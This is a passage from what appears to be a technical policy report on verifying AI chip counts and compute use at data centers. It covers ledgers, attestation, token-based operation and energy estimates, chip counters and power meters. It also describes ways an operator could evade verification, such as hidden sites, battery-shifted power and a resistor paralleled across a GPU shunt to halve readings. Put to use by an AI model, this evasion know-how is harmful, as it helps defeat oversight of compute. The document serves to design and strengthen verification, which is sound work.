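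Inspectors who pick chips from the ledger and look for them on site can only discover chips that are listed but absent. These make the site's upper limit too high, and they may be in use elsewhere. To find chips that are present but unlisted, which make the limit too low, inspectors have to pick rack positions at random and check whether the chips there are in the ledger.

The formula also assumes that an inspector who selects a missing chip will notice that it is missing. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send AI servers to China. Prosecutors allege that inspectors were meant to see thousands of non-working replicas carrying the labels of servers that had already left (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer*). Prosecutors did not charge the company, which said it had cooperated.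 One of the three men has since pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

If the allegations are true, every one of those replicas could have passed a check of serial numbers alone. *Near-Term Verification Methods* recommends that inspectors also test whether equipment works and check labels for signs of tampering. It suggests using serial numbers as a first screen, then confirming them by *attestation*, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it. In his talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposed combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. He said that much of the technology exists but nobody has standardised it.

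Attestation shows that a chip exists but doesn't show where it is. A trusted server at a known location can help locate the chip by timing its reply, since signals take time to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods* estimates that a network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip firmware. The method works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network, and a determined adversary can interfere with the timing.

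The same paper proposes a less technical test. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request went out.

These checks cover only the moment of inspection, but the ledger is supposed to cover a whole month. Baker and colleagues suggest covering the time between inspections by putting an electricity meter on the *power distribution unit* that feeds each server. Even a coarse reading shows whether a server was on, though not how many of its chips were working. Tamper-evident seals and cameras would show whether anyone had interfered with the meters. *Near-Term Verification Methods* adds that each camera should be in view of another, so that the second records any tampering with the first.

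Repair and access records help the verifier judge whether chips are leaving at a plausible rate. The paper cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, the example facility would replace about four chips a month. Newer chips or heavier use could make the rate several times higher, but a ledger showing 300 removals in a month would still need an explanation.

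| Check | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling serial numbers | Listed chips are present | Inspectors choose the sample, and each label is on the right chip |
| Attestation | A genuine chip is switched on | Nobody has copied its secret key |
| Timed replies | The chip is near a known server | The server and its measurements are trustworthy |
| Return requests | The chip was probably in the country | The deadline is too short to bring it from abroad, and staff can recognise a substitute |
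| Meter on each server's supply | When the server was on | All of the server's power passes through the meter |
| Seals | Whether anyone opened the equipment | Inspectors examine the seals, and nobody can replace one unnoticed |
| Cameras | Hardware entering or leaving | The cameras cover every route, and the footage is genuine |
| Repair and access records | Who handled which chips, and when | Someone other than the operator can confirm them |

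### Chips at other sites

Suppose two operators each declare a facility like the example, and each can account for all 7.2 million chip-hours. The second also owns 10,000 chips in a building it never declared. The ledgers, readings and camera footage from the declared sites could be identical for both operators, so more accurate instruments at those sites wouldn't reveal the undeclared chips.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. The IAEA's early safeguards relied heavily on inspecting facilities. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods*, this reliance contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to use a much broader range of information about each country.

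For AI, *How to Catch a GPU* examines how large an undeclared site must be before its size and power use reveal it. The paper measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building |
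| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive |

The paper concludes that outsiders can still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from satellite images, and that detection becomes much harder below that. In one test, software for recognising data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are less specific, because a utility can see a constant 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. At 0.1 megawatts, a site's load looks like that of millions of commercial customers.

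The example facility is therefore about the smallest that outsiders could expect to find. A site a tenth of its size would probably escape notice, but at 40% utilisation it could do about 10^24 operations in a month, enough to reach the strictest proposed limit on training.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Rahman writes that data centers big enough for frontier AI can't be hidden because they use too much power and space. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious, saying that nobody can fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the upper end would draw around 130 megawatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure for 100,000 H100s. The caution seems justified, since the 10,000 figure is based on a single study using public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

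Ownership records give another rough limit. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centers covers only 15% of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a hundred times as many as in the example facility, though most of the million may well belong to ordinary small owners.

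The number of hidden chips doesn't have to keep growing. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, as in Shavit's scheme, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement took effect.

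## Estimating computation and energy from logged tokens and model calls

The example facility's ledger assigned 1 million chip-hours to customer requests. To check a figure like that, a verifier has to use the log's token counts to estimate operations, chip time and energy separately. In one set of measurements, generating a token took about forty times as much energy as reading one, even though both took nearly the same number of operations.

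### What the log has to record

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 downloadable model versions. They routed every request through a program that recorded prompt tokens, cached tokens and generated tokens. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) adds that energy per token also depends on the number format, the hardware, the serving software and how many requests the server handles together. A log that supports all the estimates below would need these fields:

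| Field | What the verifier needs it for |
|---|---|
| Model version | Looking up the model's size and structure |
| Active parameters | Number of weights used for each token |
| Input tokens | Work of reading the prompt |
| Cached tokens | Part of the prompt that the server did not process again |
| Output tokens, including hidden reasoning | Number of generation steps |
| Context length | Amount of earlier text each new token draws on |
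| Batch size | Number of requests sharing each step |
| Number format | Peak speed, and bytes to read per weight |
| Chip type and number | Peak speed, memory speed and power |
| Start and end times | Chip time, and matching with meter readings |

Batch size is probably the hardest of these to log well. Modern servers add new requests and remove finished ones at every step, so the batch limit in the server's settings can be far from the number of requests it processed together. The verifier needs the average batch size over each request's lifetime.

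### Operations per token

To process a token, the chip multiplies each of the model's active parameters (weights) by a number and adds the product to a running sum. This is two operations per parameter, so a *forward pass* (one run through the model) takes about 2*N* operations per token for a model with *N* active parameters.

The model also compares each token with the earlier text, a step called *attention*. In each layer, comparing a new token with one earlier token takes about 2*H* operations, where *H* is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). Combining the results takes another 2*H*. With *L* layers and *C* tokens of context:

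$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2N + 4LHC$$

A standard model without separate experts has roughly 12*LH*² parameters, so attention adds a fraction *C*/(6*H*) to the basic estimate. If the width *H* is 12,000, a context *C* of 7,200 tokens adds 10% and a context of 72,000 tokens doubles the total. While the model reads a prompt, *C* averages half the prompt's length. Some newer models use forms of attention that take less computation and need a different formula.

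Training takes about 6*N* operations per token, where *N* is the number of parameters. The forward pass takes about 2*N*. The backward pass takes about 4*N*, half to calculate how a change in each weight would affect the model's error and half to do the same for each intermediate result. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly the figure Shavit's paper used.

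The chips may do more arithmetic than the model requires. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) estimate training operations with a formula that gives eight operations per parameter per token, although they describe it as six. The extra two match a second forward pass, in which chips recompute discarded intermediate results. With this recomputation, a run that needs 6 × 10^24 operations would execute 8 × 10^24.

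If a reported utilisation of 40% counts only the operations the model needs, chips that repeat every forward pass are working at 53% of their peak. The verifier should compare the needed operations with a legal limit on training, and all executed operations, including the repeated passes, with measurements from the hardware.

### Correcting the token count

*Mixture-of-experts* models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A verifier who used the total would overestimate the model's operations about eighteenfold. An operator could exploit that mistake to hide unlogged computation, because the estimate for the logged tokens would be far higher than the computation they required.

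Cached prompts cause a similar error. When a new request begins with text the server has already processed, the server can reuse the stored results instead of running a new forward pass on those tokens. The verifier should leave reused tokens out of the 2*N* term but still count them towards context length, because each new token attends to them.

*Speculative decoding* has the opposite effect. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the small model guesses four tokens and the large model accepts two and adds a third, the large model has processed five positions to produce three tokens, and the small model has used additional computation.

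Speculative decoding can save energy despite the extra arithmetic. In tests on 11 models, *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) found that a server using it for a single request needed as little energy per token as an ordinary server handling two to eight requests at once. The log should record both how many guesses the large model checked and how many it accepted.

A server may also generate text that nobody receives, such as when a customer disconnects or when the server generates several answers and returns only the best one. A log built from delivered text or customer bills would omit those tokens. From here on, "computed tokens" means all tokens the model processed, whether or not anyone received the output, but not cached tokens.

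### How 15% of peak capacity can fill a month

Suppose the example facility's log for the month adds up to 10^13 computed tokens, on a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and no separate experts. Leaving attention aside:

10^13 × 2 × (2 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^24 operations

That is about 15% of the 2.6 × 10^25 operations that 10,000 H100s could do in 30 days. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for most of the month, or they may have spent the whole month processing these tokens at well below full speed.

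The difference between prefill and decode explains this. During prefill, the chips process all the tokens of a prompt together, so they can load the weights from memory once and use them for thousands of tokens. During decode, the chips produce only one token per request at each step and must reload the weights for the next. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

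In 16-bit format, the model's weights take up 400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so we assume the operator spreads the model over eight chips. Each chip can read 3.35 terabytes per second (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*), so the eight together need about 15 milliseconds to read all the weights. At peak speed, they do the arithmetic for one token in 0.05 milliseconds, so they could do the arithmetic for about 300 tokens in the time they need to read the weights once.

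If each group of eight chips serves 46 requests at a time, it produces 46 tokens per step and uses 15% of its peak arithmetic. At that rate, the facility's 1,250 groups would need the whole month to produce 10^13 tokens. In this example, no chips are idle and the log is complete.

Longer contexts slow the chips further. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text at every step, the server keeps a *key-value cache* for each request and reads it whenever it generates a token. If the cache takes half a megabyte per token of context, 46 requests with 4,000 tokens each add 92 gigabytes to the 400 gigabytes of weights. Each step then takes 23% longer, and generating the month's tokens would take 37 days.

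If nearly all of the 10^13 tokens were input, however, the chips could have processed them in under 12 days at 40% utilisation, using 2.8 million of the facility's 7.2 million chip-hours. A verifier who wrongly believed that decode had filled the month would miss the other 4.4 million chip-hours. At the same utilisation, those could supply 6.4 × 10^24 undeclared operations, about twenty times the number used to train GPT-3.

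The verifier therefore needs separate counts of input and output tokens, plus the batch size, to judge whether the claimed chip time is reasonable. It also needs a good model of how fast the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, where the task is to estimate the best achievable utilisation and the chips' expected power draw for a given workload and cluster.

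### Joules per token

Vellaisamy and colleagues measured both phases on an H200, which is similar to the H100 but has more memory and higher memory bandwidth. They gave Llama-3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) sixteen prompts of 2,048 tokens each. Reading the prompts and producing one token per request took 1,028 joules, or 0.03 joules per prompt token. Extending every answer to 512 tokens raised the total to 11,455 joules, an increase of 1.3 joules per additional token.

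Batch size and text length change these figures a great deal. The table shows GPU energy divided by generated tokens, so it includes the energy used to read the prompt. The last three rows come from *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and are for Nvidia's newer B200 chip.

| Source | Model and chip | Requests at once | Workload | Joules per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
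| Vellaisamy and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, H200 | 1 | 512 tokens in, 512 out | 4.87 |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, H200 | 16 | 512 in, 128 out | 0.55 |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, H200 | 16 | 2,048 in, 512 out | 1.40 |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, H200 | 16 | 512 in, 8,192 out | 2.36 |
| Chung and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, B200 | 128 | Conversation, about 630 out | 0.21 |
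| Chung and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, B200 | 512 | Conversation, about 630 out | 0.15 |
| Chung and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, B200 | 128 | Reasoning, about 7,000 out | 0.31 |

The larger model used less energy per token because it ran on a newer chip that handled far more requests at once. Chung and colleagues also used vLLM, a server program built for production, while Vellaisamy and colleagues used a general research library, so a commercial operator would probably use less energy per token than the first four rows show. Yang and Armour note that serving one request at a time can take substantially more energy per token than serving at full load.

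Prefill also takes less time and energy per token when prompts share a step, up to a point. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model on an H100 took 25 milliseconds to process one 512-token prompt and 29 milliseconds to process four together. Energy per prompt token fell from 12 to 4.5 millijoules, but rose to 21 millijoules with eight prompts of 4,096 tokens.

Ignoring prefill, the step in which the model reads the prompt, is risky when estimating energy use for agents, which often send long prompts and get short answers. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that long prompts raise prefill's share of the energy. Some studies still treat prefill as negligible. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) fitted a straight line to its measurements, in which energy in joules equals 1.72 times the number of generated tokens, minus 6.48. It cites the small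 constant as confirmation that prefill uses very little energy. But the constant is negative, and prefill can't use negative energy, so the line is only a rough description of the measurements.

Token counts alone are a weak guide to energy use. Yang and Armour compared pairs of model configurations and found that the one generating more tokens used less energy in 18–24% of cases. Two configurations with almost the same token count differed 23-fold in energy use.

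Active parameters alone aren't enough to estimate energy either. Chung and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token with an ordinary model of 32 billion. The ordinary model needs roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token but used only 3.56 times as much energy. A larger mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters used more energy than the ordinary model because its 235 billion total parameters needed more chips.

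The effect of the number format also depends on batch size. Eight-bit numbers halve the data the chip reads for each weight but require extra conversion steps. With 8 to 16 requests at once, Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit versions used more energy than 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons, typically 30% more. With 65 to 256 requests, the 8-bit versions used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, typically 11% less.

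### How well a calibrated model can predict energy

Since so many factors matter, a fixed number of joules per token won't do. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, predict the energy of each generated token from the data the chip reads and the time it takes:

$$e = c + \alpha\,\frac{M}{B} + \beta K(C+1) + P\tau$$

Here *M* is the size of the weights and *B* is the average batch size, so *M*/*B* is each token's share of the weight data read. *K* is the cache size per token of context and *C* is the average context length. The extra 1 accounts for writing the new token's cache entry. The last term multiplies the time per token, *τ*, by a fitted power, *P*. The other constants are also fitted, separately for each combination of model, chip and software.

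The formula fits well even though it contains no count of operations. Niu and colleagues tested it on batch sizes and context lengths they had not used for fitting, and the average error for any setting was at most 3.73%. On one type of chip, the error reached 29% with only the time term and 35% with only the data terms.

Constants fitted on one GPU also gave predictions within the same limit on a second GPU of the same type. This suggests that a verifier could calibrate the formula on its own chips and apply it to an operator's chips of the same type.

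The tests covered only the decode phase of three fairly small models (7 to 14 billion parameters). They also used each run's actual duration. A verifier would have to get that duration from the log or predict it, and any error in it would carry over into the energy estimate.

A simpler formula from Vellaisamy and colleagues splits a request's energy into a fixed part and a part for each generation step. In the examples they report, it fitted the energy of requests with answers of 128 tokens or more to within about 7%, but was off by 5% to 39% when answers had 10 tokens. Agents produce many such short answers when they call tools.

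All these figures cover only the GPUs, whereas a meter on the server or the building also measures the energy used by other processors, memory, fans and idle machines. *TokenPowerBench* reports that GPUs use over 60% of a server's energy. Yang and Armour cite measurements from Google's services in which total energy was about 1.7 times that of the active AI chips.

### Predicting the energy of a training run

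A common shortcut for estimating training energy is to multiply chip-hours by the manufacturer's rated maximum power. Newkirk and colleagues tested it on *nodes*, servers that each contain eight H100s. They combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark results, which gave them about 117,000 power readings across nine workloads. Even the most demanding workload drew an average of 7.8 kilowatts per node, 76% of the rated 10.2 kilowatts.

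Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a power curve that starts at the node's idle power, 1.86 kilowatts, and flattens as the operations per node increase. On the workloads used for fitting, the curve's energy estimates were off by 11% on average. Estimates based on rated power were off by 37% for the whole node and 27% for the GPUs alone. On four workloads not used for fitting, the curve's average error was 5.4%. They suggest that the error was lower because those runs kept the chips busier.

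The calculation was tested on only four training runs, which used at most 64 nodes each, while commercial runs use thousands. It also relied on knowing the length of each run. If the example facility's 1,250 nodes trained all month at 7.3 kilowatts each, they would use 6.6 million kilowatt-hours. An error of 5.4% would be about 350,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly 800 times the energy used by the engineer's job in March.

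Customer-serving workloads can be harder to predict from power. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3 70B on a server with four H100s. Power levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts once requests arrived at 25 per second. When they sent the same 1,000 prompts at higher rates, the server finished sooner and used less energy.

### The cost of one agent task

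Suppose an agent running on the same 200-billion-parameter model has to fix a bug in a program. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and makes 20 model calls. Each call produces 500 tokens, and between calls a tool adds 1,500 tokens of results. Because each prompt includes everything that came before, the prompts grow from 10,000 tokens on the first call to 48,000 on the last. The 20 prompts add up to 580,000 tokens, most of them repeated.

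The agent also starts two sub-agents, whose reports come back to it as tool results. Each sub-agent begins with 5,000 tokens and makes five calls of the same kind. Together they add 90,000 input tokens. In total, the task takes 30 model calls, with 670,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens.

The server has to process all 670,000 input tokens if it caches nothing, but only 60,500 if it caches everything it can. Waiting for tools can increase the number, because a server short of memory may delete an agent's cache while a tool runs and rebuild it for the next call. The operator might also reserve the eight chips for this one agent, leaving them idle while it waits.

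The low estimate below assumes full caching, 16 requests at a time and no reserved chips. The high estimate assumes no caching, one request at a time and ten minutes of idle time on reserved chips. Both include the computation for attention and assume that prefill runs at 40% utilisation and decode at full memory bandwidth.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computed tokens | 75,500 | 685,000 |
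| Operations | 3.8 × 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^17 |
| Chip-seconds for prefill | 76 | 810 |
| Chip-seconds for decode | 160 | 1,840 |
| Chip-seconds spent waiting | 0 | 4,800 |
| Total chip-hours | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| GPU energy, kilowatt-hours | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The energy figures assume that each working chip draws 300 watts in the low case and 700 watts in the high case. For waiting chips, they use the 72.5 watts that Vercellino and colleagues measured for idle H100s. A waiting chip that keeps a model loaded may draw more.

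The two estimates differ about ninefold in the task's operations and about thirtyfold in its chip time and energy. A log that gives only the total input and output tokens is consistent with both. Recording the cached tokens would remove most of the uncertainty about operations, but chip time also depends on the batch size and on whether the operator reserved the chips. The verifier also needs the sub-agents' records, because with full caching their ten calls account for 36% of the computed tokens.

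If customers ran 100,000 such tasks a day for a month, the tasks would use about 200,000 of the facility's 7.2 million chip-hours on the low estimate and about 6.2 million on the high one.

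## What chip counters and power meters measure

Chip counters and power meters can narrow the wide range that token counts leave, because they measure how busy the hardware was whether or not anyone logged the work.

### What the counters on a chip report

AI chips contain counters that engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. On Nvidia's chips, a program called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) usually collects them. According to Nvidia's documentation, it takes one reading per second by default and at most ten. The definitions below draw on that documentation and on the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide for users of a Harvard research cluster. A *multiprocessor* is one of many identical computing blocks on a GPU, and *tensor cores* are the circuits inside it that multiply matrices.

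| Reading | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Engine activity | Share of time that any part of the computing engines was active | How much of the chip was active |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of cycles in which the multiprocessors had work assigned | Whether they were calculating or waiting for data |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active | Number format, and whether the model needed the result |
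| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which memory was moving data (about 80% at best in practice) | What the data was for |
| Clock | Cycles per second | What happened in each cycle |
| Power | Watts, averaged over a short window | What happened outside the window |
| Energy | Joules since the counter last started | When the chip used them |

The "GPU utilisation" shown on a monitoring screen usually measures something close to engine activity. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, so a program that keeps just one of them busy all day gives a reading of 100% while using under 1% of the chip. Ordinary work can also give a reading of 100% while the chip does arithmetic slowly, as in the earlier example where the facility's chips generated tokens all month at 15% of their peak.

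Tensor activity is much closer to what a verifier wants, since most of the arithmetic in a language model runs on the tensor cores. A rough conversion is:

operations ≈ tensor activity × clock × operations per cycle × seconds

An H100 running at 40% tensor activity and full clock speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour in 16-bit format and twice as many in 8-bit, but the overall tensor counter can read 40% in both cases. If the chip has slowed its clock by 10% to stay within its power limit, both operation counts fall by 10%, so the verifier also needs the clock reading.

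Most of these readings cover only the moment or interval in which software collected them. If the monitoring program stops for ten minutes, the readings for those ten minutes are permanently missing. The energy counter, however, keeps a running total, so the difference between two readings shows all the energy the chip used between them. The engineer's unlogged job in March would have added about 7 kilowatt-hours to the counter on each of the 64 chips. The total can reset to zero when the driver restarts, so a verifier would also need a record of restarts.

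Vellaisamy and colleagues measured energy with this counter because the ordinary power reading averages over a second and blurs short decode steps. According to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), Nvidia's data-center chips have the counter, but most of its workstation and consumer cards don't. One set of newer server cards had it even though Nvidia's command-line tool listed it as missing. The paper's software labels every energy figure with the method that produced it and never accepts zero as a measurement, which would be sensible for a verifier too.

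AMD's chips also keep a running energy total, but AMD's *List of Available Metrics* shows that it is not always available. When an operator divides a chip into partitions, only the first partition reports energy. The total is also unavailable through the hypervisor, the software that splits a machine among several tenants.

### Gaps in the chip's own power readings

A GPU measures its power with a *shunt*, a small resistor in the supply line. The voltage across the shunt gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. Yang, Adámek and Armour (*Part-time Power Measurements*, 2023) tested these readings on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. On about 20 of the GPUs, they could also connect an external meter between the power supply and the GPU.

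The researchers' main test used a program that switched regularly between heavy arithmetic and sleep. The A100's power reading updates every 100 milliseconds, so they made each cycle of work and sleep last about 100 milliseconds too. A sensor that averages over the whole interval should then give a constant reading halfway between high and low power, as an RTX 3090 gaming card did. The A100's reading swung up and down, so its sensor was averaging over only part of each interval. The researchers then simulated sensors with different averaging windows, and a window of 25 milliseconds in every 100 best matched the real readings. The H100's "instant" reading has the same window, so it misses 75% of the chip's running time.

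On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, the sensor covered even less, measuring the GPU for 20 milliseconds in every 100. Its "instant" GPU reading also included the CPU's power.

These gaps can cause large errors in short measurements. When Yang and colleagues ran nine real programs once each and used the readings without correction, the energy error averaged 39% and reached 70%. They reduced it to about 5% by repeating each program, shifting its timing relative to the sensor and discarding the first readings. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which introduces a faster external sensor, reports a similar problem on a newer Nvidia workstation card, whose built-in readings missed brief dips in power between phases of a calculation. An AMD card's built-in energy readings closely matched those from the external sensor.

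The gaps matter less when a verifier adds up a month of readings. A month contains about 26 million intervals of 100 milliseconds, so the missed parts should average out unless the workload repeats in step with the sensor. An operator might try to arrange that, but Yang and colleagues found no way for users to control when the sensor's measurement window starts or to synchronise with it.

The remaining 5% error is harder to remove because it comes from the shunt, whose resistance is never exactly its nominal value. Nvidia's documentation at the time listed accuracy as within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error grew in proportion to power, to around 35 watts on a chip drawing 700. According to Vercellino and colleagues, Nvidia's guidance now also puts the error at 5%.

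If the errors on different chips are independent, they nearly cancel across a large facility. An error of 5% on each of 10,000 chips would leave an error of about 0.05% in the total. But manufacturers may fit shunt resistors that are all slightly off in the same direction, and the two GPUs that Yang and colleagues used to test real programs both read about 5% low. Each GPU's error was almost perfectly consistent, so a verifier could check a sample of chips against an external meter and, if they shared a bias, correct the readings from the rest. The cumulative energy counter may avoid the 75% gap, since *Minibatch persistency* describes it as adding up energy in hardware, but it probably depends on the same resistors.

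### Meters outside the chip

External meters also measure current and voltage. Some measure current with a shunt, which can only be installed by opening the circuit. Others use a clamp that senses the magnetic field around a cable, which is easier to install but generally less accurate. Data centers mostly distribute alternating current, so a power meter must multiply current and voltage many times in each cycle and average the results.

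For a single server, calibration error can be very small. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a laboratory meter on the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. The meter has an error of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of its measuring range. With the range set to 16 amps and 250 volts, the range error is 1.6 watts per supply at any load. The total possible error is about 9 watts, or 0.25%, when the server draws 3,520 watts, and about 1.6% when it idles at around 420 watts.

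Fitting such meters to thousands of servers would be expensive, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that they need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters. Operators can instead meter each rack or the whole site, but a meter farther from the chips shows less detail. Li and Li (2025), in *AI Load Dynamics*, recorded the current on both sides of a workstation's power supply while its GPU trained and ran language models. The GPU's current jumped between nearly zero and 25–30 amps within a fraction of a second, but the supply's internal energy storage smoothed the fastest changes before they reached the wall outlet.

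This smoothing removes detail from the power curve but changes the energy total little. Larger energy stores can shift a facility's draw from the grid by minutes or hours. A battery that can run a 10-megawatt facility for five minutes holds about 830 kilowatt-hours, nearly twice what the engineer's job used. If the job ran from the battery, a meter on the grid connection would show nothing unusual until the battery recharged, while a meter at the servers would record the job's power use as it ran. A verifier working from the grid meter therefore needs to know the battery's charge at the start and end of each period.

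A meter at the grid connection misses electricity generated on site, so on-site generators need their own meters. Power smoothing can also make the site meter count energy that no chip used for computation. When thousands of chips stop at once, the supply system has to store or dispose of the surplus energy, and Li and Li mention resistor banks as one way to dispose of it.

### From the grid connection to the chips

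Suppose the example facility's grid meter records 9 million kilowatt-hours in a month, and a separate meter records 1.85 million for cooling and other equipment outside the servers. To find out how much electricity reached the chips, the verifier has to allow for losses at each conversion.

Li and Li put the efficiency of the first transformer at 98.5–99.2%. The *uninterruptible power supply*, which keeps the servers running from batteries during an outage, typically passes on 94–96% of its input at full load. Another transformer stage can lose 1–2%. The table uses the middle of each range and assumes errors of 0.5% for the grid meter and 2% for the cooling meter. The last column assumes every error is in the same direction.

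| Point in the supply | Energy (million kWh) | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Grid meter | 9.00 | ±0.5% |
| After the first transformer | 8.90 | ±0.9% |
| After subtracting cooling and other equipment | 7.05 | ±1.6% |
| After the uninterruptible power supply | 6.69 | ±2.7% |
| At the servers, after a further transformer | 6.59 | ±3.2% |
| At the chips | 3.8 to 5.0 | ±14% |

The last step adds the most error because the GPUs' share of a server's energy is uncertain. The lower limit uses the 60% share from *TokenPowerBench*. The upper limit uses 76%, because eight H100s at their rated 700 watts each would draw 5.6 of the 7.3 kilowatts that each server averages in this example. A verifier could narrow the range by running known workloads on the same type of server.

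An error of 3.2% at the servers is about 210,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run more than 450 jobs like the engineer's. Meters on the servers themselves would avoid most of this error, reducing it to about 16,000 kilowatt-hours if they matched the laboratory meter's 0.25%.

Without a separate meter for cooling, the uncertainty would be far larger. Li and Li describe a reference design in which computing equipment uses 7.4 of the site's roughly 10.5 megawatts, or 70%. Vercellino and colleagues say the share can be as high as 90%. Of 9 million kilowatt-hours, the equipment could therefore have used anywhere from 6.3 to 8.1 million. The conversion losses may also differ from those in the table, because data centers often run at 30–50% of rated capacity, where equipment efficiency is different.

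A difference between rated and measured power also doesn't mean that a facility has spare capacity. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulation of a 10-megawatt training facility, all the servers were in use at times, but power never rose above about 7.3 megawatts because the real jobs in the simulation didn't push the chips to their limits.

### Who controls each reading

The chips' own energy counters could give a better estimate than ±14%, but the operator controls the machines that report the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of a server can reset, forge or suppress its GPUs' counters. Sending the readings to another company doesn't solve this. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a monitoring service that gathers DCGM data through an agent, a small program running on each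 enrolled machine. The operator could interfere with that program or leave a machine unenrolled.

With attestation, the chip signs its readings, so the verifier can check which chip sent them and which firmware it was running. The signature doesn't show that the sensor was accurate. Overclockers already add metal across shunts, the resistors used to measure current, so that their graphics cards can draw more power than the manufacturer allows. If an operator added a resistor of equal value in parallel with the shunt, the sensor would measure half the real current, and genuine firmware would sign the false reading.

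| Reading | Who controls it | How it could mislead a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip counters | Operator | Software alters, resets or withholds them |
| Attested chip counters | Operator has the chip, manufacturer controls the firmware | Someone alters the sensor or extracts the key |
| Operator's rack or server meter | Operator | The operator changes its calibration or its data |
| Verifier's sealed meter | Verifier | Power reaches the servers by another cable |
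| Grid meter | Usually the electricity company | Generators and batteries supply power behind it |

A sealed external meter is the easiest of these to trust, but it can't count operations. Comparing its readings with the chip counters helps check both. If the counters on a server's eight chips add up to 3 kilowatts while the meter shows 7, either another component is using an unusual amount of power or the counters are wrong. The verifier would still have to work out how much computation the measured energy could have supported, which depends on how efficiently the operator could run hidden work.

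### Counting operations on the chip

A meter built into the chip would count operations directly, so the verifier would not have to estimate them from energy use. It would need to resist tampering and sign its totals because the chip's owner might want to falsify them, which today's counters are not designed to prevent. The meter would count every operation the chip executed, including repeated calculations, so the verifier would still need the log to work out what the operations were for.

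*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of its four levels of readiness. Mechanisms at that level are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Facility power monitoring gets the highest rating, though only for coarse detection. The assessment compares three designs for an on-chip meter:

- **Many small blocks.** Thousands of security circuits spread across the chip each reduce a usage allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of them, at up to 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each is physically exposed.
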